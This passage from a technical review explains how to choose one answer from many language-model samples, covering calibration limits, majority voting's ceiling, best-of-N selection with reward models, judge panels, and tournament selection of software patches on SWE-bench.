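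Unreliable checks are one likely reason for the small gain. Zhang and colleagues rated each kind of check by how well it separated correct candidates from incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation. The model's judgements of individual claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and its judgements of whole answers between 0.61 and 0.72. Asking about individual claims would be far more efficient if the replies were perfect, but in practice those replies were the less useful ones. Coverage was the other obstacle. In one collection, the pool had no correct answer to select for 706 of the 1,333 questions on which the majority vote failed.

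### Self-evaluation without an answer key

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) uses two indistinguishable worlds to show a limit on how well a model can supply the missing evidence by assessing its own answers. The paper is about calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. A model's calibration error is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

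Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in every answer. In one world, 90% of the answers are right and the calibration error is zero. In another, they are all wrong and the error is 0.9. The model produces the same answers and confidence scores in both worlds, which differ only in which answers are correct. Any method that estimates the error from the model's output therefore gives the same estimate in both, and that estimate must be off by at least 0.45 in one of them. Using more questions, more samples per question or access to the model's internal workings won't change this, and neither will adding a second model as a judge if its opinions are also the same in both worlds.

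Wang puts the general limit at 1/2, or at L/2 if L is less than 1. L is the greatest rate at which the gap between confidence and accuracy may change as confidence changes. Only extreme cases reach 1/2, such as a model that is completely confident and always wrong.

The theorem rests on three assumptions. The method has no labels, meaning no correct answers to compare with. It has to work in the worst case, so a world in which a capable model gets everything wrong counts as much as any other. And its task is to estimate the calibration error, which is different from selecting the best answer in a pool. Wang concludes that a model's self-reported rate of false statements has no information content at all. That follows if we take every possible world seriously, but not if we have good reason to think that the model, or its judge, knows the subject.

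In Wang's own data on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions, three models tended to be right more often when they were more confident, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Confidence was more weakly linked to the size of the calibration gap, and that link was statistically insignificant for two of the three models. A selector might be able to use the relationship between confidence and accuracy, but these correlations compare different questions. A model that is less confident on the questions it tends to get wrong may still be unable to pick the best of several answers to one of them.

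Labels remove the impossibility, as they do for the detectors that Karbasi and colleagues studied. But Wang shows that when the labels come from a random sample of questions, the best achievable error shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of their number, so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many labels.

### Is an unrecognised correct answer useless?

There are at least four ways to benefit from a correct answer even if no selector can recognise it.

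One option is to submit several answers, as the owner of a suitcase with a three-digit lock can. Trying ten different combinations succeeds 1% of the time, and trying all thousand always succeeds, so a generator that produces 993 different combinations in 5,000 draws would be quite useful. But this works because the lock shows which combination is correct by opening, so the owner needs only the time and permission to keep trying.

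Submitting several answers can also help even if nobody checks each one, as long as one success makes up for all the failures. Ten lottery tickets with different numbers have ten times the chance of one ticket, even though the buyer has no information about which number will win. This doesn't contradict the 1/M limit, which applies to a system that must return one answer, because the lottery allows several. The approach works only if wrong answers do little harm. A surgeon with ten possible diagnoses can't perform an operation for each, because the unnecessary operations would injure the patient.

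Sometimes information from outside the pool later shows which answer is right. A list of 50 possible scores for Saturday's football match may well include the correct one, and anybody can pick it out on Saturday evening, but by then it is too late to bet. A proposed design for a new material can be just as valuable after waiting years for a laboratory test. The later information helps only if the answer is still worth having by then.

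A late verdict can also help with the next choice if the situation repeats. Someone who tries answer 5 in the original construction and finds it incorrect knows to avoid it from then on. That knowledge doesn't help if a new incorrect answer is hidden every time.

Combining candidates can give a good answer even if no single candidate is right and nobody picks the best. Suppose a hundred people guess the weight of a pumpkin. If their errors are independent, centred on zero and typically about 10 kilograms, the average of the guesses will typically be off by about 1 kilogram. But an average, like a vote, carries information only if the guesses depend on the truth, so that a heavier pumpkin produces higher guesses. When the generator picks uniformly from 1 to 1,000, the average of 5,000 draws is about 500 whatever the correct answer is.

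A system can also rewrite its candidates. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) proposes using a critic's detailed findings to write better ones. A remark such as "the third step divides by zero" can lead to a correct answer that the pool didn't contain. This depends on the critic's diagnosis being accurate. If the critic is equally likely to make that remark whether or not the third step is faulty, the remark provides no reason to trust the rewritten answer over the original.

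Some combinations of answers need no signal about which answer is right. A traveller who can't tell which of two weather forecasts is right can pack both sunscreen and an umbrella. This replaces two answers that are each right in one world with a third that is acceptable in both, much as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner can output numbers that belong to every language that is still possible. Many questions have no such answer. If the correct total of a tax bill differs between two worlds, no single number is correct in both.

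Finally, most of the candidates may be correct, as in the original construction. If 999 of 1,000 answers are correct, one draw is enough for many purposes, and its value comes entirely from the quality of the generator. That accuracy is less reassuring when a wrong answer does serious damage. If each command has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erasing a company's records, the chance of erasing them at least once in 1,000 independent uses is 63%. Sampling several commands each time and picking one without further evidence does not change that risk.

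### Signals from outside the samples

A signal that differs between worlds can restore the selector's advantage. Sunkaraneni and colleagues list several: execution, tests, proof checking, type information, constraints, and a learned reviewer with information relevant to the task. If the answers in their construction were programs and the incorrect one crashed, running answer 5 would cause a crash only in world 5. Running each candidate once would then identify the incorrect answer, which a million more samples could not do.

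The signal can be weak, because Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove that repeating independent comparisons can amplify a small edge. But it has to be about the candidates being compared. They show that a reliable check on finished answers doesn't necessarily help choose among unfinished ones.

The learned reviewer differs from the other signals on the list because it is usually another language model, and may make the same mistakes as the generator. Its approval is evidence only to the extent that it would have rejected the candidate if the candidate had been wrong. One way to make it more likely to reject wrong candidates is to give it information that the generator's samples don't contain, such as the rest of the code that a program has to work with.

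## Thousands of answers to one mathematics problem: choosing by vote, score or judge

Many mathematics problems have a short final answer, such as 42 or 3/7, so a program can easily count how many candidate answers agree. Identifying a correct one without an answer key is much harder. In 2024, Brown and colleagues measured this difficulty on 128 problems from MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. They drew 10,000 answers to each problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta released that year, and graded an answer as correct if its final result matched the key.

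They then tried three selectors that don't use the answer key. A majority vote returns the most common final answer. Best-of-N selection returns the answer that scores highest under a reward model, a separate model trained to score answers. A weighted vote combines the two by counting each answer in proportion to its score.

Between 100 and 10,000 samples per problem, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool, rose from 82.9% to 98.44% (126 of 128 problems). The selector that improved most over this range returned a correct answer for 40.50% of problems at 100 samples and 41.41% (53 problems) at 10,000. The additional 9,900 samples per problem put a correct answer in the pool for about 20 more problems, but this selector returned a correct answer for only about one more.

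The extra coverage came from problems on which correct answers are rare. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) re-analysed the same samples and found 44 problems that the model almost never solved. If a correct answer turns up five times in 10,000, the problem counts towards coverage, but five votes are too few for that answer to be chosen. Iyengar puts the accuracy of voting at about 43%, slightly higher than the original figures but just as flat.

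Some of these rare successes may be luck, because a final answer can match the key without any valid reasoning behind it. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that answers MATH problems correctly 0.27% of the time, got at least one correct answer on 57% of problems when given 10,000 attempts at each. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) reports a similar result for Mathstral-7B, an older model, which gave the right final answer at least once in 4,096 attempts on 23 of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random from that range would be expected to get 29 or 30 of the problems right in the same number of attempts.

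Brown and colleagues checked by hand whether correct answers on GSM8K, a collection of easier word problems, came from valid reasoning. They read 105 of the small Llama model's solutions with the right answer, and over 90% followed valid steps. Even on problems that the model usually got wrong, 11 of the 15 solutions they read were valid, and three of the other four were for a problem with a wrong answer key. So for GSM8K at least, the solutions contained evidence that a careful reader could have used to recognise a correct answer, unlike the indistinguishable answers in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' construction. Brown and colleagues did not do the same check for MATH.

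### Why a vote stops improving

As the pool grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether that is right or wrong. Bay and Yearick conclude that, over a set of problems, the success rate of the vote approaches

$$\text{share of problems whose most common answer is correct}.$$

They call this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, the most common value in a set of data. The ceiling does not depend on the number of samples. Taking more samples moves the success rate closer to the ceiling, which can lower the rate.

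Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. The remaining 30% is scattered over so many other wrong answers that each is very rare. If ties are broken at random, the vote does as follows:

| Samples | Coverage | Vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 11% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

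The vote improves at first because it eliminates the scattered answers, which a single attempt would return 30% of the time. After that, further samples mainly make the most common wrong answer more certain to win. At 100 samples, that answer has about 40 votes on average and the correct one about 30, so the correct answer is already unlikely to win.

When accuracy is averaged over a set of problems, gains on some can mask losses of this kind on others. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single answers with votes among 64 answers on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Self-consistency is the usual name for this kind of voting. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. For Llama-3-8B, it raised the average from 27.3% to 31.3% but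 lowered accuracy on 65.7% of the questions.

These results are compatible because the gains were fewer but larger. If voting lowers accuracy from 15% to zero on six questions and raises it from 40% to 100% on two others, it harms three quarters of the questions it affects, yet the average goes up. Someone with many questions to answer would still choose to vote, but someone who cares about one particular question might not, if they could tell which kind it was. Bahuguna tried using agreement among the first few answers to decide when to vote, and this did no better than always voting.

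Bay and Yearick measured the gap between voting and coverage in two sets of samples published by other researchers. In Brown and colleagues' samples from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, coverage reached 100%, while voting levelled off at 87% accuracy. The second set had 256 answers per problem from a model with only 1 billion parameters on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. Coverage rose to 88%, while voting levelled off at 45% accuracy by about 64 answers per problem.

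Larger models of that generation also had a gap. Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, re-analysed Brown and colleagues' MATH samples from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Coverage rose from 80.0% to 95.2% between 16 and 1,024 samples, while the vote stayed near 60%. Adding the success rates of single attempts, which Bay and Yearick report, gives the oracle-gap recovery, the share of the possible gain that the vote achieved:

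| Problems and model | Samples | One attempt | Vote | Coverage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% | 43% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% | 30% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 1,024 | 48% | about 60% | 95% | about 25% |

All three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. The proof that a ceiling exists applies to any model, but the ceiling's height depends on the model and the problems.

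### Where voting works

In the table, voting raised every model's success rate by at least ten percentage points, without a second model, training or an answer key. When voting was new, the gains could be larger. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote among 40 answers raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model from 2022, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

A correct answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, so it can win with 20% of the votes if the wrong votes are spread across many answers. Wins without a majority made up more than half of the vote's successes in Bay and Yearick's MATH-500 data. The model's most common answer was correct on 45% of the problems, but it gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of them.

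In the worked example above, the vote fails because 40% of the answers make the same mistake and only 30% are correct. If that 40% were split evenly between two mistakes, the correct answer would lead, and the vote's accuracy would approach 100% instead of zero as samples were added, even though single attempts would be no more accurate. Li and Li calculate a more extreme case, in which 30% of attempts are correct, 10% produce no answer and 60% are wrong. If all the wrong attempts agree, a vote among 16 attempts is right 7.4% of the time. If they are divided equally among 32 wrong answers, it is right 88.7% of the time.

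This suggests that varying the problem, so that the same mistake doesn't recur, can improve a vote without improving the model. Li and Li tested this on Word16, a word-sorting task. They shuffled the input differently for each attempt, which left the accuracy of single attempts almost unchanged but raised the accuracy of the vote by 21.1 percentage points.

Even a simple check can help a vote if it is complete, meaning that it never rejects a correct answer. A correctly sorted list must contain exactly the same words as the original, so a program can discard any list that has lost or gained a word. When Li and Li did this before counting the votes on 384 new inputs, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 92.2%. The check corrected 69 results and spoiled none. It couldn't have spoiled any, because a complete check removes only votes for wrong answers, and removing those can't make the correct answer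 lose.

Voting can also need fewer samples than planned. If one answer has nine of the first twelve votes and another has three, the last four of sixteen can't change the winner. Li and Li stopped at such points in 16-sample votes, which saved between 28% and 30% of the samples and didn't change any of the results.

The size of the majority can also indicate when to withhold an answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports tests in which four models from different families answered the same questions. On MATH-500, all four agreed on 85% of the problems, and their shared answer was right 99.5% of the time. On two years of AIME problems, they all agreed on only about 16, but were right on all of those. On GPQA, however, a unanimous answer was right only 76.9% of the time.

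Agreement among repeated answers from one model can be even weaker evidence that the answer is right. In Bahuguna's tests on GPQA Diamond, when Qwen2.5-7B's answers agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama-3-8B the figure was 28.6%, lower than when its answers disagreed most. Random guessing among the four options would be right 25% of the time. Multiple-choice questions are also a hard case for voting because the wrong votes are split among only three options, whereas a wrong calculation can end in almost any number.

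### Returning the answer with the highest score

A vote counts only final answers, regardless of how the model reached them. A score can take the whole solution into account, so a single well-reasoned answer could be chosen over a thousand copies of a common mistake.

The easiest score to obtain is the model's own confidence. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen2.5-7B preferred its chosen option to the next best one when it wrote the option's letter. Across all questions, high confidence was 5.9 percentage points more common among correct answers than among incorrect ones. But this was because the model was more confident on some questions than on others. A selector has to choose among answers to the same question, and among those, confidence did not reliably differ between correct and incorrect ones.

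A reward model adds outside information, because its training data include people's judgements or answer keys. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a scorer on graded solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The scorer estimates how likely the reasoning would be if the proposed answer were given in advance. Selecting by this score succeeded 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a vote. This shows that a learned score can come close to perfect selection, though Countdown doesn't need one because anyone can check an answer by doing the arithmetic.

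Reward models sometimes give wrong answers high scores, and choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to select these mistakes. The risk grows with the number of answers. Similarly, if one applicant in a thousand cheats on a test, an employer who hires the top scorer is unlikely to hire a cheat from ten applicants but will probably hire one from ten thousand.

Suppose, for example, that half of a model's answers are correct. The scorer ranks correct answers above most wrong ones, but one answer in a thousand is wrong and still gets the highest score. The selector succeeds if the pool has at least one correct answer and none of these high-scoring wrong ones. It succeeds 50% of the time with one sample, 99% with ten, 37% with 1,000 and less than 1% with 5,000, even though the share of answers the scorer misjudges stays at one in a thousand.

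Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how bad this can get in general. They measure a selector by its regret, which is how much worse its answers are on average than an ideal selector's. They measure the scorer by its error ε, where ε² is the average squared difference between an answer's score and its true quality, over all the answers the model might give.

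If every answer is either right (quality 1) or wrong (quality 0), and the model is right with probability p, their upper bound for returning the best of N answers is

$$\text{regret}\lesssim e^{-pN}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where ≲ means "at most, apart from a constant factor". The bound applies once N is at least 1/p.

The first term covers generation failures. It is close to (1 − p)^N, the chance that the pool has no correct answer, and it shrinks quickly as N grows.

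The second term covers selection failures and grows with N. An answer can be selected only if it is among the N samples, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance of appearing in a single sample. Selection can therefore make any answer, including one that the scorer badly overrates, up to N times as likely as it would be in a single sample. The average squared error of the selected answer's score can then rise from ε² to as much as Nε², and taking the square root converts this back to an ordinary error.

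With p = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and the constant factor left out, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.07 at N = 50. The bound is lowest near N = 90, where it is about 0.11. At N = 10,000, the first term is almost zero and the second has reached 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

The true regret might be much smaller than the upper bound, so Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For a given error ε and number of samples N, there are problems on which best-of-N selection has a regret of roughly √(Nε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. As in the example of the special wrong answers, the scorer's errors in these problems are concentrated on answers so rare that they appear only in large pools.

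When answers vary in quality instead of being either right or wrong, a good choice of N may not be enough to match the best possible method. The first term of the bound can then shrink as slowly as 1/N, so N has to be larger, which also increases the second term. For every N, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the regret is at least roughly ε^(2/3), while the best possible method achieves about ε. If ε is 0.01, these regrets are about 0.046 and 0.01.

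Their own method, inference-time pessimism, achieves this by not always choosing the answer with the top score. It picks an answer at random, with a probability that depends on how far the answer's score exceeds a threshold. A separate setting, rather than N, limits how much the method can raise any answer's probability, so further samples can't push the result below a guaranteed level.

These are worst cases, and a good scorer may do much better. Huang and colleagues tested several scorers on GSM8K with pools of 8,192 answers from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Best-of-N selection was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer with the weakest scorer and 13.1% more accurate with the strongest. Pessimism avoided the loss with the weakest scorer but made no significant difference with the strongest, so the choice of scorer affected accuracy more than the selection rule did.

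### Asking several judges

Another option is to ask a language model whether each answer is correct. Such a judge makes mistakes, so one can ask several judges and accept an answer if most of them do. This helps if their mistakes are independent, but adding judges doesn't help when the same wrong answers convince most of them.

Iyengar worked out exactly when extra opinions help. Let T₁ be the probability that one judge accepts a correct answer, and T₉ the probability that a majority of nine does. Let F₁ and F₉ be the same probabilities for an incorrect answer. The system returns one of the accepted answers at random, and the pool is large enough that some will be accepted. Then nine opinions lower the share of accepted answers that are correct, compared with one opinion, exactly when

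$$\frac{F_9}{F_1}>\frac{T_9}{T_1}.$$

Extra opinions do harm if they increase the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. The same holds for any other odd number of opinions.

Iyengar gives an example in which 40% of a model's answers are correct. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive. Each judge has a 75% chance of accepting a persuasive wrong answer and a 5% chance of accepting any other wrong answer, so a single judge accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A very large panel accepts 60% of them, because it accepts all the persuasive ones and none of the others.

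When a panel accepts more wrong answers than one judge would, the effect on the share of accepted answers that are correct depends on how the judges treat correct answers. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, the panel accepts 90% too, and the share falls from 56% with one judge to 50% with the panel. If each judge instead has a 60% chance of accepting any correct answer, independently of the others, a large panel accepts almost all of them, and the share rises from 46% to 53%.

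Both patterns occur in practice. Iyengar used published data in which eight language models judged answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from 2024. Each opinion came from one of the eight, picked at random. The effect of asking for nine opinions instead of one was:

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
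| Change in success rate, 4 candidates | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +1.2 points |
| Change in success rate, 64 candidates | between −0.3 and +0.1 points | +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A single judge would probably accept such an answer, and a majority vote almost certainly would. A majority vote also rejects some wrong answers that only a few judges accepted, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On GPQA, wrong answers were more often accepted by only a minority of the judges, so a majority vote rejected many of them. The data don't show why the judges shared more of their mistakes in mathematics than in science.

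When judges share mistakes, a panel is worth less than its size suggests. Bay and Yearick use a formula from survey research, where people from the same household tend to give similar replies. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. They cite a study of nine judge models with an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine worth about two. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three.

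Every opinion also uses part of the budget that could have gone to another candidate. Iyengar counted one opinion as equal to one answer and compared fixed rules with the best possible division of the budget. Always asking for nine opinions lost 1.7 percentage points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, while always asking for one lost 0.1 and 2.6. The right number therefore depends on the subject, and on GPQA a few extra opinions help but nine are too many.

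The best selector can also differ between subjects. In the same data, a score that combined many weak judges and reward models selected a correct answer for 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for panels of judges. On GPQA, the combined score was correct for only about 43% of questions, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge. Iyengar recommends trying the options on a small set of questions with known answers.

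Judges are particularly appealing for proofs, which have no final result to compare or count. In *GTBench* (2026), a language model and human experts graded proofs in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. The model accepted 27% of the proofs by Mistral Large 3, while the experts accepted 12%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 36% and 21%. The two sets of grades were close for GPT-5, whose proofs were mostly correct. This pattern is a problem for selection, because a strict judge is most needed when most of the proofs are wrong.

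### Measurements on newer models

Newer models gain much less from extra attempts on the tests used in 2024. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, solved 98% of MATH-500 with one attempt per problem and 99.6% with 15, at about 15 times the cost. In these tests, a model picked the most consistent answer instead of strictly counting votes. A smaller Gemini model's accuracy peaked at around 10 attempts and then fell slightly.

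On easy questions, the strongest current models have almost no gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, one of these models, scored 97.8% on a single attempt and had 97.9% coverage with four, so a perfect selector would add a tenth of a percentage point. Cheaper models have more to gain. GPT-6 Luna, with little reasoning time, scored 63.0% on one attempt and had 79.0% coverage with four.

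The gap widens again on harder problems. On problems from the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a model with 397 billion parameters was right on 82% of its attempts and had 93% coverage with 16 attempts, according to *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026). In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a set of difficult physics tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 26% of single attempts and had 50% coverage with five. The difference in each case is what a perfect selector could add, but these figures don't show how much of it a vote or a judge would achieve.

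In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured votes on 150 recent contest problems, using three openly available models from 2025. A vote among 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and coverage was 87.7%. That gap of about 9 percentage points compares with 57 for the small Llama model with 10,000 samples. The gap is smaller partly because using far fewer samples keeps coverage down, but the vote was also right nearly twice as often as the Llama model's, on harder problems.

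The cause of the remaining errors has also changed. With the small Llama model, the pool contained a correct answer for almost every problem that the selector got wrong. In Ma and Zhang's tests, when the vote was wrong, the pool contained a correct answer only 43% of the time. The other 57% were generation failures, with no correct answer in the pool to choose.

Ma and Zhang therefore also tried generating new answers and using them to overrule the vote. Eight more answers from the same model, written in the same way, almost never changed the result. Programs worked better. Ma and Zhang had the model write eight programs to calculate the answer, ran them, and overruled the vote if at least six agreed on a different answer. For every 100 votes, this corrected about 2.6 wrong results and changed no correct ones. The computer does the arithmetic instead of the model, though a program can still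 solve the wrong problem.

They also let a more accurate model overrule a weaker one. This improved the weaker model's results at some settings, but it never clearly beat using the better model alone. When the weakest of the three models supplied the original 16 answers, discarding them and taking a vote among the better model's eight answers was more accurate.

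## Eight patches for one software fault: choosing with a weak judge

Two correct repairs for the same software fault may change different lines in different files, so votes are harder to count than they are for answers to a mathematics problem. Selectors usually rely instead on a language model to read and judge the repairs. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how well this works on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 issues reported in open-source software projects.

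Each task consists of a project's code and the text of one issue. The answer is a patch, a set of changes to the code, and it counts as correct if the patched code passes hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, attempted every task eight times. On each attempt it worked as an agent, reading files and running commands in the project before submitting a patch.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues stored the eight patches and had a selector choose one without seeing any hidden test results. They used those results only afterwards, to score the choice and measure coverage. Because the pool never changed, they could compare many selectors on the same patches.

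### From eight patches to one

The judge was also GPT-5.4 nano, and it saw only the issue and the patches. The selection had three steps:

1. Critic votes. The judge reads one patch and decides whether it resolves the issue without breaking anything that worked before. Each patch gets five such votes, and the selector drops any patch with no "yes" votes.
2. Comparisons. For every remaining pair, the judge first writes down what it thinks is causing the fault and what each patch changes. It then names the better patch or declares a tie. It sees each pair in both orders, and a patch wins only if the judge prefers it both times.
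3. Tournament. A patch gets one point for each pair it wins and nothing for a tie. The selector returns the patch with the most points, a rule known as the Copeland score.

The second step shows the judge the two candidates in both orders because the order can affect its verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that even a fairly accurate judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the candidates were swapped.

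A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, or 335 out of 500. The pool held at least one correct patch for 79.0% (395 tasks), and the selector returned a correct one for 76.4% (382 tasks). The oracle-gap recovery was therefore

$$\frac{76.4-67.0}{79.0-67.0}=78.3\%.$$

The 67.0% comes from a separate run. A patch picked at random from the pool is correct 68.4% of the time, and recovery measured from that baseline is 75%.

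The system failed on 118 tasks. For 105 of these (89%), none of the eight patches was correct, so even with a perfect judge the system would have solved only 13 more. Sampling more patches from the same model would hardly have helped either, because doubling the pool to 16 raised coverage by only one task, to 79.2%.

Using different models may help more. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) used pools of only three patches, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. Each model alone solved about 76% of the tasks, while the pools contained at least one correct patch for 84.4%. For comparison, the two leading entries on the public leaderboard each solved 396 tasks (79.2%), according to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026). That paper also cites an audit that found quality problems in over a quarter of the tasks.

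Generating eight patches cost about $0.90 per task, and judging them with one comparison vote per pair, without critics, added only $0.07. This setup already solved 75.5% of the tasks.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues also tried a simpler selector, with three votes per pair and no critics, on pools from four models. The table compares it with picking at random and with returning the patch whose text is most similar to the others, which needs no judge:

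| Model that wrote the patches | Random pick | Most similar patch | Comparator | Coverage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 67.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 57.4% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 62.6% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

The four pools have similar coverage, but recovery varies from 27% to 69%. On the Gemma pool, the comparator did worse than returning the shortest patch, which was correct 62.8% of the time. But choosing the shortest patch doesn't work as a general rule, because on the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pool it was correct only 29.4% of the time.

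Picking by similarity helped a little in all four pools, and other researchers have found much the same. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, sampled four patches per task from OpenAI's open gpt-oss models. Picking one at random solved 44.9% of the tasks, and picking the one whose text was most similar to the others solved 48.0%. They also measured agreement by comparing which internal parts of the model were active as it processed each patch. Picking by that measure solved 48.2%, practically the same.

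### How a slight preference can become a reliable choice

Why should a small model be able to judge its own patches at all? A slight edge may be enough, because Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that repeated independent comparisons amplify it. If the pool contains a correct candidate, the probability of selecting an incorrect one or none at all is at most

$$k^2(1-\beta)^m e^{-2r\sigma^2}\;\le\;k^2 e^{-\beta m-2r\sigma^2}.$$

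The symbols have these meanings:

- k is the number of candidates in the pool.
- m is the number of times the critic examines each candidate. A single rejection eliminates it.
- β is the probability that the critic rejects an incorrect candidate on one examination. The theorem assumes that it never rejects a correct one.
- r is the number of comparator votes on each pair, an odd number, and the majority decides.
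- σ is the comparator's edge over chance on each vote.

The proof follows one incorrect candidate through the selection:

1. It survives all m examinations with probability at most (1 − β)^m. Every correct candidate survives.
2. It then meets a correct candidate. On average, the correct one gets a share of at least 1/2 + σ of the votes, so it fails to win only if its share falls at least σ below that. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−2rσ²).
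3. There are fewer than k² pairs of one correct and one incorrect candidate. The probability that something goes wrong in at least one of them is therefore at most k² times the product of the two probabilities above.
4. If nothing goes wrong, every correct candidate beats every surviving incorrect one. Suppose U incorrect candidates survive. Each correct candidate then has at least U points, while an incorrect one can beat only the other U − 1 incorrect ones. The winner must be correct.

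The last step is why the selector uses a full tournament. The guarantee holds however badly the judge ranks two correct patches, or two incorrect ones, against each other.

Without a critic (m = 0), keeping the error below 0.05 with eight candidates requires

$$r\ge\frac{\ln(64/0.05)}{2\sigma^2}\approx\frac{7.15}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured edges of 0.40 for a judge of mathematics answers, and of 0.09 and 0.04 for a judge of patches with and without access to the project's code. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, so these edges would require:

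| Edge | One vote is right | Votes per pair | Votes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 90% | 23 | 644 |
| 0.09 | 59% | 443 | 12,404 |
| 0.04 | 54% | 2,237 | 62,636 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of votes. The bound is somewhat pessimistic because it uses 64 correct-incorrect pairs, while eight candidates can form at most 16. Using 16 in the formula lowers the first figure to 19 and the last to 1,803, which is still large for a single software fault.

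A good critic would reduce these numbers quickly, but real critics sometimes reject correct candidates. If a critic does this with probability γ on each examination, m examinations add mγ to the bound. With γ = 0.04 and m = 5, the increase is 0.20, four times the error we wanted to allow.

The selector in the experiment was more lenient than the one in the theorem, since it dropped a patch only if all five critic votes went against it. This raised the success rate from 75.8% without a critic to 76.4%. Requiring all five votes to be "yes" gave a rate of 76.0%.

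### More votes from the same judge

Selection errors persisted in the experiment, although the theorem implies that they disappear as the number of votes grows. Sunkaraneni and colleagues report that, with GPT-5.4 nano as the judge and no critics, one vote per pair solved 75.48% of the tasks, three votes 76.16%, five votes 76.19% and fifteen votes 75.89%. Going from three votes to fifteen increased the cost of judging from $0.21 to $0.96 per task and solved no additional tasks. The drop in tasks solved is between one and two, so it may well be due to chance.

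This is probably because a judge who rereads the same two patches tends to repeat the same mistake. For example, two judges could each be right 60% of the time, but the first has a 60% chance of being right on every pair, while the second is always right on 60% of the pairs and always wrong on the other 40%. If each judge voted 101 times on each pair, the first judge's majority would be right about 98% of the time, while the second's would still be right only 60% of the time.

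We can describe the second judge's problem in two ways. Across all pairs, its errors are strongly correlated, so the votes aren't independent. On any single pair, the votes may be independent, but the edge is negative on 40% of the pairs. The theorem requires a positive edge on every correct-incorrect pair, but researchers measure average edges.

Direct measurements suggest that many judges resemble the second one. Yang and colleagues asked small Qwen3 models to judge the same pairs of answers several times and found that the errors had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97. By the formula that Bay and Yearick use for panels, fifteen votes with a correlation of 0.95 are worth about 1.05 independent votes. On a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, the smallest model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. For models from the company MiniMax, the correlation was about 0.7,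 so even an unlimited number of votes would be worth less than one and a half independent ones.

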